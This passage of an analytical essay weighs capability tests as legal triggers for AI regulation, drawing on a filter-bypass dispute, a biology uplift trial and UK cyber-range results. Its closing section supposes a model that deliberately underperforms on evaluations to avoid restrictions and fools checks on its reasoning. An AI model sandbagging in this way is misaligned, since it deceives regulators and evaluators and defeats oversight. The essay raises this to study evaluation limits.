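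If Amazon's report was the reason, the government stopped one company's models for something that its competitors' models could also do. But officials who learned of one flaw in Fable 5's filters could reasonably have feared a more serious one. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with filters added, and Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

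The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. During the 18 days the controls were in force, the company had no written standard to check for what it had to fix. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious such a bypass is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it.

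Officials could have measured the first of these before sending the letter by giving other models the same tasks. A published rule requiring this comparison might not have changed their decision, but it would have given Anthropic something definite to challenge.

### A trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the most direct way to test a capability is to see what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this, and its results are the ones the biosecurity forecasters tried to predict. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other half could use the internet but not AI.

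The comparison with the internet also matters legally because all three state laws exclude risk from information that is already public in much the same form, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for stages of making a virus. They had no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

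| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

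The trial couldn't rule out a sizeable benefit from AI, because hardly anyone completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent in the internet group and 40.4 percent in the AI group. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

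Two developers had meanwhile decided to treat models used in the trial as dangerous. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 that August, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

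These decisions don't contradict the trial. A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability is using something like Lohn's Plausibility, and the trial did not rule out even a 2.6-fold improvement. A company that required proof of significant help would have done nothing in response to the same results. Lawmakers who write a capability threshold into a statute have to specify which rule applies, because the two rules can lead to opposite decisions for years while the evidence is limited.

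The trial is also out of date as a measure of the best models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because the models and people's skill with them have continued to improve.

### Twelve attempts on a simulated network

Testing is simpler in cybersecurity, where a model can do the whole job without a human user. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for the hardest of these networks so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

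Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak point planted for the models to find, and experts had reviewed its security design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve runs are enough to establish something. If a model's true success rate is p, it has a p^12 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. That chance falls to 5 percent at:

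p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If the runs were independent, the institute can be 95 percent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network at least 78 percent of the time. Capability tests look for something a model can do often, so they take far less time than the billions of hours of testing that would be needed to show that flight software almost never fails.

The result holds only for the conditions of the test, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes. The institute had turned off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended,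 roughly what an intruder would have after first breaking in, though they still had no passwords.

These limits matter less because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by ability rather than by the probability of successful attacks on real companies. A model reaches the level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute considers its own results to support that rating.

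An official who used a different test might have hesitated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from an outside company that tests models on real software and hardware:

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both evaluators found a large improvement from one model to the next, a kind of agreement that forecasters of extinction never reached. But the difficulty labels didn't consistently match the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Either there were too few challenges to tell the levels apart, or difficulty for people doesn't match difficulty for AI. In both cases, a law that took effect when a model could solve "hard" challenges would depend on who had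 labeled them.

### What a test score leaves out

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still fail if the testers don't bring it out. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that one model's performance improved as the UK institute gave it more computing resources. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't break into Zero Energy, but the institute accepts that it might have with more time or different instructions. In the biology trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so simply telling participants to use it more wouldn't solve the problem.

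Attackers can also try more often than testers. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. It has a 54 percent chance of failing twelve tests in a row (0.95^12), and the testers might then report that it can't do the task. An attacker who made fifty attempts would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score with them off and very different scores with them on. One reason to test without safeguards is that users can remove them from a model they have downloaded, and thieves could do the same with a stolen one, though such a test looks unfair to a company that has invested in safeguards. In earlier tests by the UK institute, the best downloadable models were only about seven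 months behind the leading closed ones on a simulated network attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Tests also quickly become too easy. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the easier network attack used in those earlier tests. The AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but it was completed the first time anyone used it. A threshold of "completes Zero Energy" would already fail to distinguish between OpenAI's two newest Astra models, and the institute hasn't yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy.

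Even the institute's estimates of the pace of progress have gone out of date. It measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. A legislature that used the first rate to set a threshold meant to last a year would have set it about half as high as the second rate implies.

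The probability of harm depends on the attackers and their victims as well as on the ability to do harm. Defenders also routinely find software flaws in order to fix them, and Anthropic maintains that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing beyond such routine work. Anyone who wanted to derive a probability of catastrophe from the Zero Energy result would have to estimate everything the test left out, and would face the difficulties that Murray and colleagues met in modeling cyberattacks.

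A capability threshold avoids that calculation, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and when a target is "hardened". The institute describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than its April network but says it can't quantify the difference. A legislature can settle such questions by vote, as it does with speed limits, but the current laws leave developers to settle them for their own models.

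Some dangers would cross no threshold. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated concentration of power among the five most severe risks from AI, but it isn't among the harms listed in California's SB 53. The law also counts damage only from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the law's limit, but no single fraud would come near it. A model could also fall just short of a company's thresholds for biology and hacking, yet be very useful to a group that needed both capabilities. If separate teams test for each danger, neither has a reason to object.

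### Whether the faults can be corrected

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that people find and fix these faults, and there is good evidence for this. The UK institute discovered its own set-up error. In the next version of Zero Energy, it will test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which will show how much the extra access helped. Anthropic could answer Amazon's report by running the same tasks on other models.

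The biology trial can also be improved by recruiting more people. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 630 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, by a standard calculation. That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, which would be expensive, but a government could pay for it. Adding more forecasters would not improve an estimate of extinction by 2100 in the same way.

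Capability thresholds also meet the other conditions for a legal trigger better than forecasts of catastrophe do. Each score measures one model, so a developer isn't restricted because of what its competitors do. If the law requires testing the model as people will use it, the developer can change the result by adding safeguards. A score also remains true after the law takes effect, while a forecast may not.

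The corrections may come too late, however. The novice trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out the following February, after developers had released newer models. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A law could require the tests to be complete before release and let a regulator replace old tests without a new vote. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses the problem of tests that become outdated. For each systemic risk, a developer must define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, so there is always a higher threshold to test against.

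The reply is weakest for loss of control. In a hacking test, the model has good reason to do its best, because its task is to break in. But a model trying to avoid restrictions might deliberately do badly, and repeating the test would give the same misleading score. Testers can look for this by training the model further on the task, or by examining its reasoning and internal activity. However, a model that can fool the first test may also fool these checks, which would leave the regulator with a reproducible but misleadingly low score.
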